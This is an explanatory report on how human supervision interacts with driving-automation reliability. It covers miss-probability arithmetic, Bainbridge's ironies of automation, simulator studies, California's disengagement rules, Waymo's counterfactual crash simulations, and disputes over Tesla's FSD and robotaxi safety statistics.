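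Drivers and driving systems can have trouble with the same hazards, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. Suppose a car meets 10,000 hazards, of which 9,000 are easy to detect and 1,000 are hard. The system misses 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 290 in total. The supervisor would miss 2% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Both will miss about 102 hazards, including half of the 200 hard ones that the system misses. Multiplying 290 by the supervisor's average miss rate of 6.8% would give only about 20.

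Engineers might then fix all 90 of the easy errors. The system would make 31% fewer errors, but the number that both miss would fall only from 102 to 100. The miss probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.5, although the supervisor was just as attentive as before. A rising miss probability is therefore not proof of complacency. The pair also does no worse in this case. It would do worse only if the supervisor became worse at catching the remaining errors, or if retraining introduced new ones.

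Strigini (2021) similarly argues that the benefit of an automatic safety monitor depends on which hazardous states the main system gets into. A supervisor can also be well suited to catching the system's errors. For example, an attentive driver can easily see a red light that the system is about to run, so supervision should work well against that error.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation of why *m* should rise as *f* falls comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

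Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator who once moved a process smoothly to a new setting may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. Yet operators usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, when they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge also mentions a concern that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running the process manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. People who learn to drive in cars that mostly drive themselves could likewise never acquire manual driving skills.

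Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In a sudden takeover, the operator has to make decisions with very little of this information.

Bainbridge adds that watching is no easier, because of the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found. An alarm could do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A computer may also make decisions faster, and from more information, than any person could check, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For instance, a car that steers against the pull of a soft tyre keeps going straight, so the driver may not notice the tyre until the system can no longer correct for it.

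Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Car companies have mostly done the opposite. Uber trained the operators of its prototypes much more thoroughly than Tesla trains its customers to supervise FSD, which is far more capable.

Driving differs from running an industrial plant. Drivers who sometimes drive manually still get some practice, and a car can often stop, which an aircraft in flight can't. But driving leaves much less time to respond. When a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response instead of a human one. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, "the process should not be built". Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and doesn't estimate how quickly the miss probability rises.

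### Experiments on reliability and attention

To measure *m*(*f*), researchers would have to give each of several groups of drivers a system with a different error rate and count the errors each group missed. Driving studies have mostly measured other things, such as trust or gaze.

*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) compared drives with and without automation errors. Participants could play a game during the drives. When the automation made errors, they looked at the road ahead more often and at the game less often, and both differences were statistically significant. Errors also lowered their trust. These results fit Bainbridge's argument, but drivers can look at the road and still miss an error, as the Gothenburg crashes showed.

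*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reviews several other studies of how reliability affects takeovers and calls the results inconclusive. In one online study, people were more willing to take over from unreliable automation. In another study, drivers swerved harder during takeovers both when the system was reliable and explained itself well and when it was unreliable and explained itself poorly. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites 2007 research by Bailey and Scerbo on impaired monitoring, but is itself a simulator study of trust at several levels of reliability.

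The most useful numbers come from an experiment that wasn't designed to vary reliability. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested 91 students at the Delft University of Technology on a desktop simulator. Twenty-six of them supervised a Level 2 system, half with a hand on the wheel and half without. All of them also did a number-memory task on a laptop beside the screen. Each drive lasted about 2 minutes 45 seconds. After a minute, a fallen tree appeared about 5 seconds ahead, and a minute later a stalled motorcycle about 2 seconds ahead. The system drove straight at both without a warning.

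In the hands-off group, 10 of 13 people didn't respond to the tree, but only 2 of 13 didn't respond to the motorcycle, even though they had less time. The researchers attribute the improvement to learning from the first failure. If so, experiencing a failure one minute earlier cut the share of people who didn't respond from 77% to 15%. But some participants may have been unsure at first whether they were allowed to intervene. The group with a hand on the wheel didn't improve; two people failed to respond each time.

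If supervisors who have just seen a failure and those who haven't differ by no more than a factor of five, making the system more than five times as reliable would still make the system and supervisor together safer. But results from 13 students in a drive of less than three minutes can't establish that limit. A driver who has gone a year without seeing a failure may behave differently from one who has gone a minute.

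The existing experiments therefore don't show that *m* rises fast enough to make the pair worse, but they don't rule it out either, because researchers can't easily reproduce errors as rare as a mature system's. de Winter, Stanton and colleagues ran two simulator experiments in which drivers had to intervene about every 3 minutes. At 100 km/h, that is once every 5 km, 20,000 times as often as the mature system in the table makes errors. Repeating the failures also makes participants expect them. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people can become highly practised at responding to a few kinds of failure.

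A study on real roads would avoid this problem but would require a huge amount of driving. At one dangerous error per 100,000 km, observing 100 errors would take 10 million km, or 200,000 hours at 50 km/h. Only a company with a large fleet could collect that much data.

### Reminders and training

Reminders and training are meant to lower *m* without changing the system. NHTSA experiments on prompting distracted drivers suggest that the most effective prompts include a non-visual signal, such as a sound. But a general reminder to watch the road doesn't alert the driver to an error the system is making, and such reminders didn't prevent the crashes in Gothenburg.

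A warning about a particular hazard works much better. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes another track experiment, in which drivers didn't have to supervise and the car asked them to take over shortly before the hazard became visible. None of them crashed, and they drove about as well as they did after driving manually. But the periods of automation were shorter than 15 minutes, and such warnings don't help with silent failures.

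For training, Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process manually for a short period in every shift, or else practise on a simulator. For a driver, this could mean switching the system off for part of each trip. Simulators can prepare people for rare failures only if the trainers know about them, so Bainbridge also recommends teaching general strategies. It would be hard to persuade millions of customers to do any of this regularly.

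A company could also keep people alert by making the system fail more often on purpose. Bainbridge advises against this because operators would stop trusting the system. On the road, deliberate errors would also be dangerous, since the supervisor would miss some of them.

Koopman proposes going beyond reminders to what he calls attention management. The car would help the supervisor stay attentive and would refuse to drive if that failed. When the supervisor stopped paying attention, the car would drive more cautiously, and if the supervisor still didn't respond, it would stop somewhere safe. In the formula, more cautious driving lowers *f* when *m* is high.

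### Deliberate limits on capability

A manufacturer can also leave out functions that work well but not well enough. Koopman's example is a car that has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row. Hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it runs the next one, whereas drivers would be ready every time if the car stopped at only half the signs.

A function that usually works can be less safe than no function at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car never stops at stop signs by itself, and its driver, who knows this, overlooks 1 in 10,000 of them. A second car fails to stop at 1 in 1,000 signs, and its driver misses 28% of those failures, so it runs about 1 sign in 3,600. That is almost three times the rate of the first car, whose driver does all the work. If the second driver's miss probability stays the same, the automatic function is safer only if it fails at fewer than 1 in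 2,800 signs.

The limit has to be obvious to the driver. Koopman considers the warning "might not detect all traffic lights" useless because it doesn't tell drivers what to look for. An ordinary driver may not realise that a system can read vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones. Where the limit is a matter of degree, such as how thick the fog is, he thinks the car should enforce it.

Limiting a system's functions reduces safety if the missing functions would have prevented more crashes than they caused. Tesla makes this point in *Article 39*, a safety case for FSD (Supervised) addressed to European regulators. It argues that the European rules for Level 2 systems prevent the software from taking safe actions it has learned from training data and make it less useful, so fewer people benefit. The argument is sound unless a function reduces the driver's attention by more than it reduces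 errors, which makes the driver and system less safe together.

### Letting the human drive and the computer intervene

Another option is for the human to drive and the computer to step in, as automatic emergency braking already does. If the driver makes *d* dangerous errors per kilometre and the computer fails to correct a share *c* of them, the main term becomes *d* × *c*. Boredom doesn't affect a computer, so *c* should not rise just because the driver rarely makes a mistake.

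Cabrall and colleagues tested this arrangement with four of their other groups. An eye tracker checked whether the driver was looking at the road, and the computer took control if the driver looked away for 3 seconds. In two of the groups, it took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. The computer returned control when the driver had looked at the road again for 4 seconds or, in those two groups, when the danger had passed. Another group drove without automation.

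People who supervised the automation looked away from the road 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those who drove with the computer as a backup and 53% for those who drove without automation. Supervising drivers didn't respond to the hazard in 16 of 52 cases (31%). Drivers with the backup failed to notice the hazard or try to avoid it in 3 of 102 cases (3%). These rates aren't quite comparable, because the researchers used steering and brake data for the supervising drivers but relied on an observer's judgement for the drivers with the backup.

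The backup groups nevertheless hit the obstacle in 45 of the 102 cases, while the people driving without automation never did. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't regain control from the computer. Another 18 were due to malfunctions, in which the computer kept control when it should have returned it, or the reverse. In five others, the observer couldn't tell whether the driver was aware of the obstacle. The researchers had programmed the automation to drive through the obstacles, so it could not have prevented a collision. The experiment shows that people stay more involved when they are driving, but it doesn't show that reversing the roles prevents crashes.

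The researchers ask readers to compare the conditions only in relative terms, partly because a software fault made glance times twice as long as intended. They also report that the backup groups spent significantly less time off the road than the group without automation (4% compared with 7%), but their test gave a *p*-value of 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The version that waited for actual danger was in control 17% of the time, compared with 56% for the version that only tracked the driver's eyes. When drivers could see on the dashboard whether the backup was active, they also preferred the version that waited for danger, rating it 6.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the other. Hiding the backup was meant to keep drivers from relying on it too much, but this made no significant difference, and buyers would presumably learn about the backup anyway.

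Tesla's filing contains some indirect evidence for reversed roles. Its collision ratios imply that manually driven Teslas with emergency braking and similar features have about half to two-thirds fewer major collisions on non-highway roads than older Teslas without them, although the cars and their owners also differ in other ways. The main disadvantage of this arrangement is commercial, because many customers buy driver assistance to drive less and it leaves them doing nearly all the driving.

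### The dispute over relying on supervisors

Koopman objects to making an ordinary person responsible for catching the rare errors of a very capable Level 2 system, though he doesn't oppose Level 2 systems in general. A drive can go from normal to a fatal crash in a few seconds, while someone whose mind has wandered may need tens of seconds to understand the situation again. Drivers learn from experience which functions they can rely on, whatever the manual says, and respond slowly when one of those fails. If the system makes an error that an ordinary driver can't correct, such as a sudden swerve, Koopman considers it a design defect and thinks the driver shouldn't be blamed.

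Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, object to Level 2 itself. They call it "leftover allocation" because designers automate whatever they can and give the driver the rest. They compare the driver to someone whose teammate has all the instructions for a task, but who may have to finish it without notice and will get all the blame if the team fails. Researchers have known about these problems for decades, so Canellas and Haga argue that the resulting crashes are foreseeable and that manufacturers could be liable for them.

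Manufacturers have often responded to criticism by saying that the driver knew the rules. After Walter Huang died in a Tesla using Autopilot in 2018, Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang wasn't paying attention despite several warnings. Even if that is true, explaining one driver's lapse doesn't make the next lapse less likely. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) is a driver's account of how FSD's nearly perfect performance led to complacency before a crash.

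Developers have a better reply about testing. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* accepts that supervised tests put the public at some risk, but compares them to letting teenagers learn to drive beside an adult. It also argues that a prototype's frequent mistakes keep the operator alert. That is plausible for the early system in the table, but less so as the prototype improves.

Tesla now argues that safety in its customers' cars depends on the combination of the software, an educated driver, the monitoring system and built-in limits, rather than on "flawless performance" by the software. The company says that FSD (Supervised) has 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, but acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day. It also reports that drivers had received an attention warning in the 7 seconds before only 2.5% of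 513 million lane changes. The low rate of warnings doesn't show that the drivers were ready to intervene.

Koopman and Tesla could both be right, because Koopman's argument is about *m* and Tesla's collision figures measure *H*. The mature pair in the table causes less harm than the early one, even though its supervisor misses 28% of the errors. A low collision rate is a good reason to allow a system on the road, but it doesn't show that the supervisor is effective or that the company has done enough to help the supervisor.

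Koopman and Tesla disagree about what the car should do when the driver stops paying attention. Koopman wants it to drive more cautiously straight away. Tesla asked the European regulators to let FSD keep starting manoeuvres such as lane changes regardless of the driver's detected state or any attention warnings, although the car would still slow to a stop if the driver remained inattentive. The safety results Tesla lists for this request mostly cover lane changes in general, only 2.5% of which happened soon after a warning. The collision rate for those lane changes would be much better evidence.

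## What takeovers and crashes reveal about reliability

If supervised cars rarely crash, the system may be reliable, the supervisors may be alert, or both. A crash count can't separate these explanations, because the rate of harm depends on the system's error rate multiplied by the probability that the supervisor misses an error. Takeover counts come closer to measuring the system alone, but they also depend on each supervisor's judgement about when to step in.

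In a Reuters investigation republished by the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026), two former Tesla employees described video clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Reuters did not review the clips. If the descriptions are accurate, these were dangerous errors that no crash count includes, because the drivers corrected them.

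### What each count includes

| What happens | Crash count | Takeover count |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor corrects a dangerous error in time | Left out | Included |
| The supervisor takes over unnecessarily | Left out, unless the takeover causes a crash | Included |
| The supervisor misses a dangerous error | Included | Left out, unless the supervisor reacts too late |
| The system makes an error that happens to be harmless, and nobody reacts | Left out | Left out |

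Running a red light when nobody is crossing is an example of a harmless error. Engineers can find some of these errors by replaying logs, or by running the system in shadow mode while a person drives.

In the symbols of the harm formula, with *f* dangerous errors and *u* unnecessary takeovers per kilometre and a miss probability of *m*, the takeover rate is

*T* = *f* × (1 − *m*) + *u*

Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres. A supervisor who misses 1% of them makes 99 necessary takeovers and has one crash. A supervisor who misses half makes 50 necessary takeovers and has 50 crashes. An engineer who looked only at the takeovers might conclude that the second car had the better system, when the only difference is that its supervisor was distracted.

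### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies testing automated cars in California had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year. The state's rules cover systems designed for Levels 3 to 5, so they exclude Level 2 products such as FSD (Supervised). According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles (14 million km) in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver.

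The old rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered two kinds of disengagement in cars with a test operator: deactivations after the technology detected a failure, and takeovers required for "the safe operation of the vehicle." For each disengagement, the company had to describe the circumstances, the type of road and who or what initiated it. It also had to report each car's monthly mileage.

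Distance driven per disengagement is an unreliable way to rank the companies, for several reasons.

One reason is that companies had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company could report every takeover in which the operator felt uneasy, or only those in which a later simulation predicted a crash. Even the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules departs from the old rule's text, describing the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

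The choice of route also has a large effect on the average distance per takeover. Suppose a system needs one takeover per 5,000 km on highways and one per 200 km in city centres. A company that does 90% of its driving on highways and the rest in city centres would average 1,470 km per takeover, while a company testing the same system with the reverse split would average 220 km. The old reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not the distance driven on each type, so readers couldn't correct for this.

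Operators also differ in how cautious they are. Suppose two companies' systems each make one dangerous error per 10,000 km, and operators catch nearly all of them. If one company's operators make an unnecessary takeover every 100 km and the other's every 1,000 km, the first company's takeover rate will be about nine times as high. A company could lower its rate by telling operators to wait longer before taking over, but this would make testing more dangerous. The rate would also fall if operators stopped watching the road, even though crashes would become more likely.

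Even one company's figures are hard to interpret over time. According to Carrier Management, two large screens in a Tesla office in Utah showed how far FSD drove between driver interventions. A former employee said the number "would go up and down like the stock market". Some of those swings may have come from software updates, and others from changes in who was using FSD and where.

### What California requires instead

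The California DMV dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, saying the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Its *Order to Adopt* replaces them with several monthly reports, which become mandatory 120 days after the rules take effect.

A company must now report each time a test operator takes over in response to a system failure. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Each report must include the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause. Companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't leave one out because a simulation predicted no crash.

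This definition fits a broken sensor better than a bad driving decision. Suppose a learned driving system's sensors and computers work normally, but it plans a path too close to a cyclist and the operator brakes. The rules cover situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", but a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. If companies interpret the rules differently, their figures will again be hard to compare, and some of the errors that matter most in a learned system could go unreported.

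Companies testing automated cars must also report hard braking by the system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. This measure doesn't depend on an operator's judgement, and it can reveal phantom braking. But it also includes emergency stops that prevented a crash, and it leaves out cases where the system should have braked and didn't.

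Companies file a separate report when a driverless test car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it. All companies must report their mileage every month, with separate figures for testing with and without a driver. The rules don't require mileage by type of road, so the problem with route choice remains.

### Replaying a takeover

To find out whether a takeover was necessary, engineers can use counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this for its test cars around Phoenix, Arizona.

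The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. Waymo's driving software then receives the recorded sensor data and continues driving in the simulation for a few seconds. Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version might have done better partly because engineers had already learned from the same events.

Next, Waymo checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If there is no overlap, Waymo counts no contact. When the two do overlap, the recording may be misleading, because the other road user was responding to what the real car did after the takeover.

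In one of Waymo's examples, the system starts slowing for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation without the takeover, the Waymo car keeps slowing. The car behind repeats its recorded motion and drives through it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

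Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions. The model includes a reaction time and limits on how hard a person can brake or swerve. Waymo calibrated it with data from real collisions and near-collisions. If the vehicles still touch, Waymo estimates the likely injuries from the speed and angle of the impact.

The study covers 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) with trained operators in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. It includes every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. There were 20 real contacts, and the simulations added 27 that the operators had prevented. Waymo counts two of the real contacts as simulated because they would have been worse without the operator, so the totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

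| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, between crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The actual contacts alone would give a misleading picture of the system. In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Only one of the 18 actual contacts was an angled collision, but angled collisions make up 15 of the full 47 events, and operators had prevented or softened nearly all of those 15. They include five of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag.

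Other people's mistakes contributed to nearly all 47 events, including all eight of the most severe. None of the 47 was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. But Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about how often severe crashes happen.

### How the results depend on other people's behaviour

Whether a simulation ends in a collision depends on assumptions about how the other person would have reacted. In the head-on case, a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h). Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision.

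Small changes in reaction time can also change the result. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the first brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the second driver brakes equally hard after 1 second, the second car stops about 6 metres behind the first, but if the driver takes 1.6 seconds, it hits the first car at about 19 km/h. Real drivers' reaction times vary by more than this, but Waymo's model gives only one response to each situation.

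Some simulated crashes would not have happened, and some takeovers that seem unnecessary in simulation may have prevented a crash with a distracted driver. Schwall and colleagues suggest calculating a probability for each outcome instead of predicting a single one. Simulating each case with a range of reaction times would at least show which results depend on the assumed reaction time.

Waymo's model of human behaviour is also proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the cases. This matters because the company is assessing its own system.

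### How many takeovers are unnecessary

In Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9% of disengagements involved no contact. Waymo counted every time the automated mode was switched off for any reason, and only a tiny fraction of those disengagements had to do with safety, so the result is not evidence that 999 out of every 1,000 takeovers were unnecessary.

The 29 simulated contacts make up less than 0.1% of the total, so there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 340 km on average. The study doesn't report how many disengagements operators made for safety reasons. If they made 290, nine in ten of those were unnecessary by the simulation's standard, but if they made 58, only half were. The 99.9% figure is therefore little evidence of how good the operators' judgement was.

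Avoiding contact is also a low standard. A car that would have passed a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare meets it, but few people would call that safe.

Data from ordinary drivers also suggest that many takeovers have little to do with danger. In Ren and colleagues' logs and Wang and Zhou's clips, people often took over to correct the route or to start a planned manoeuvre. Neither dataset shows what would have happened without the takeover, so neither can be used to work out what share of takeovers were unnecessary.

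### The statistics of rare events

Serious crashes are so rare that a company may have none to count. If events happen independently at an average rate of *λ* per kilometre, the probability of having none in *n* kilometres is

*P*(none) = e^(−*λn*)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for *λ*:

*λ* = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a car drives *n* kilometres without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n* per kilometre. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%.

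California's new rules require a company to test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles (80,000 km) with a safety driver before testing without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Even if the car had no crashes in that distance, its true crash rate could be as high as one per 27,000 km. The minimum distance can only rule out very poor systems, which is one reason the DMV also requires a safety case.

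Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same reasoning to deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

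This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Any deaths would increase the distance required. With *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the 2013 rate, those deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive.

Showing that a system is better than human drivers can take almost as long. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the system's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting a significant difference.

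They concluded that developers can't prove a car is safe by test driving alone before they sell it. Customers have since driven much further than any test fleet. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, owners had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by early 2026. They used many software versions, so the total doesn't describe any one of them. The driving was also supervised, so even a billion miles without a death wouldn't show how the software would perform alone.

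### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD engaged in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles (8.5 million km), according to Drive Tesla Canada. With that many crashes, the margin of error from chance is only about 7%, so the dispute over Tesla's figures is mainly about which crashes the company counts and what it compares them with.

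| Tesla's claim | Crashes counted for Tesla | Comparison group | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times safer (July 2025) | Airbag crashes with FSD or Autopilot | All US vehicles, counting crashes in which a vehicle was towed | The Tesla figure leaves out less severe crashes |
| 7 times safer (November 2025) | Airbag crashes with FSD | The same | The same |
| 40 to 69% fewer major collisions (2025 data) | Major collisions with FSD, by type of road | Teslas driven manually with active safety features | Drivers choose when to use FSD |

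Tesla measures its exposure, the distance driven, from data its cars transmit. For the first two claims, it estimates the national rate from government data.

Many crashes that require a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag. For the Reuters investigation, Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan repeated the first comparison using airbag crashes for both groups. The advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. If the same correction applied to the claimed sevenfold advantage, it would fall to a little over twofold.

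Benedetti warned that even the corrected figure doesn't mean FSD is three times safer. According to Carrier Management, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average US vehicle. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. The original claim also included Autopilot, which people use on highways, where crashes are less frequent per kilometre.

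Tesla reasonably answers some of these objections by comparing FSD with its own manually driven cars. It calls this comparison "the most direct and statistically valid" one, because both groups use the same kind of car and transmit data in the same way. EVwire reports reductions in major collisions of 44.7% on highways, 68.8% on arterial roads, 49.6% on urban roads and 40.3% on local streets. Separating the results by road type removes much of the advantage that FSD would get from being used on highways.

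Comparing crash rates on the same type of road doesn't remove the effect of drivers' choices about when to use FSD. As a hypothetical example, suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and local streets have one crash per 10 million km in easy conditions and three in difficult ones, whoever is driving. If 90% of FSD driving but only 50% of manual driving is in easy conditions, FSD will have 1.2 crashes per 10 million km and manual driving 2.0. FSD would seem to prevent 40% of crashes. Researchers have found that drivers often avoid using assistance systems in complicated traffic.

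The time limit for counting a crash has a similar effect. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD if the system was on at impact or switched off within the 5 seconds before it. If a driver takes over 8 seconds before a crash, Tesla therefore counts it as a manual driving crash, even if FSD caused the danger. Federal reporting uses a 30-second limit. The difference could matter, because some drivers in Wang and Zhou's data still hadn't resolved the situation 5 seconds after disengagement. But the longer limit also includes some crashes that had nothing to do with the system.

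*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The newsletter counts 414 airbag crashes on non-highway roads from January to September, 186% more than a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. It says crashes grew faster than the distance driven.

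Some of that growth may come from a change in where people use FSD, since the non-highway share of distance rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If crashes were three times as frequent per kilometre off the highway as on it, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before on both kinds of road.

### The senators' challenge

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's figures. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they object to the airbag comparison, the age of the cars and the 5-second limit. They also note that Tesla's automatic count may miss a crash if it destroys the equipment that transmits data, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

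Missing data would make Teslas look safer than the national average, because the government's figures don't depend on a signal from the car. It should matter less when comparing them with manually driven Teslas, since those cars lose data in the same way.

The senators asked NHTSA to say by 6 July whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data. They also want carmakers to report the distance driven, the number of cars, the type of road and incidents that don't end in a crash. NHTSA says its crash reporting is an early warning of defects and isn't designed for comparing companies. That description is fair, but the current system doesn't give the agency the data to check a claim like Tesla's.

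The same figures have reached European regulators. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes an email in which a Tesla manager told Swedish officials that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. The estimate used US data and assumed that a Tesla with FSD would replace every vehicle in the country. According to Carrier Management, this included freight trucks and motorcycles.

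### Redacted federal crash reports

NHTSA's crash reports cover many companies and apply the same 30-second limit to all of them. They don't include the distance driven, so readers can't calculate crash rates from them. For example, companies have reported 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California and 237 in Texas since 2021. The California State Assembly attributes the difference to where the companies operate, and the counts don't show that California's roads are more dangerous.

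The reports could still help explain individual crashes, but Tesla regularly withholds the details as confidential business information. According to the senators, it is the only company that does so.

Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes that the website Electrek matched to redacted reports. In October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway, and later that month another stopped on a freeway in Arizona. Trucks hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. The reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged and the cars were stationary. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the area where the system was designed to operate.

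Without those details, the public can't tell why the cars stopped. Phantom braking, a driving error, may have been the cause, or the system may have stopped on purpose because the driver no longer responded to its alerts. A count of fatal crashes doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Even a complete report may not show whether a crash belongs in a system's record. In the Katy crash, FSD was engaged but the driver had overridden it with the accelerator, so the answer depends on how an FSD crash is defined.

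### Insurance data

Insurers can compare claims, usually per insured vehicle year, for similar cars with and without partial automation, so they don't have to rely on the carmaker's crash count. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW systems. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that features such as automatic emergency braking already prevented.

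This method's main weakness is that insurers usually know whether a car has the system but not whether it was on during the crash. If drivers used it for 10% of their distance and it halved the crash rate while on, total crashes would fall by only 5%, which a study could easily miss. People who buy the option may also drive differently from those who don't. These studies are therefore better evidence about what happens when people buy such a car than about how safe it is while the system is driving. They also covered simpler systems than current FSD.

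### Robotaxis with and without a monitor on board

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely. The on-board monitor supervises the car but has no steering wheel directly in front of them. By May 2026, the service had about 50 cars in Austin, and some still carried monitors.

The crash rate of cars with a monitor on board reflects the combined performance of the system, the monitor and the remote staff. Without the monitor, it reflects only the system and the remote staff, so the two rates are not directly comparable even if the software stays the same. Comparing cars with and without monitors could show how much the monitors contribute, but only if both groups drive in similar conditions. A cautious company would remove monitors first from the easiest routes and times of day, so the unmonitored cars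 might crash less often, making the monitors seem useless.

In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles (612,000 km) unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as one per 204,000 km.

Tesla gave no comparison group with this figure. Human drivers in the United States have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock. At that rate, an ordinary driver would have about a 49% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a reported crash. The record is therefore consistent with a system that is safer than human drivers, about as safe, or somewhat less safe. The result also depends on what counts as "notable", and a company that decides this after looking at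 its incidents can easily arrive at zero.

Remote operators also make crash records harder to interpret. In July 2026, Walford reported that Tesla had sent NHTSA four more robotaxi crash reports, including one classified as a remote-operator collision. If the remote operator was driving, the crash is weak evidence about the automated system's reliability. But if the operator had stepped in because the system was stuck, excluding the crash would hide a limitation of the system.

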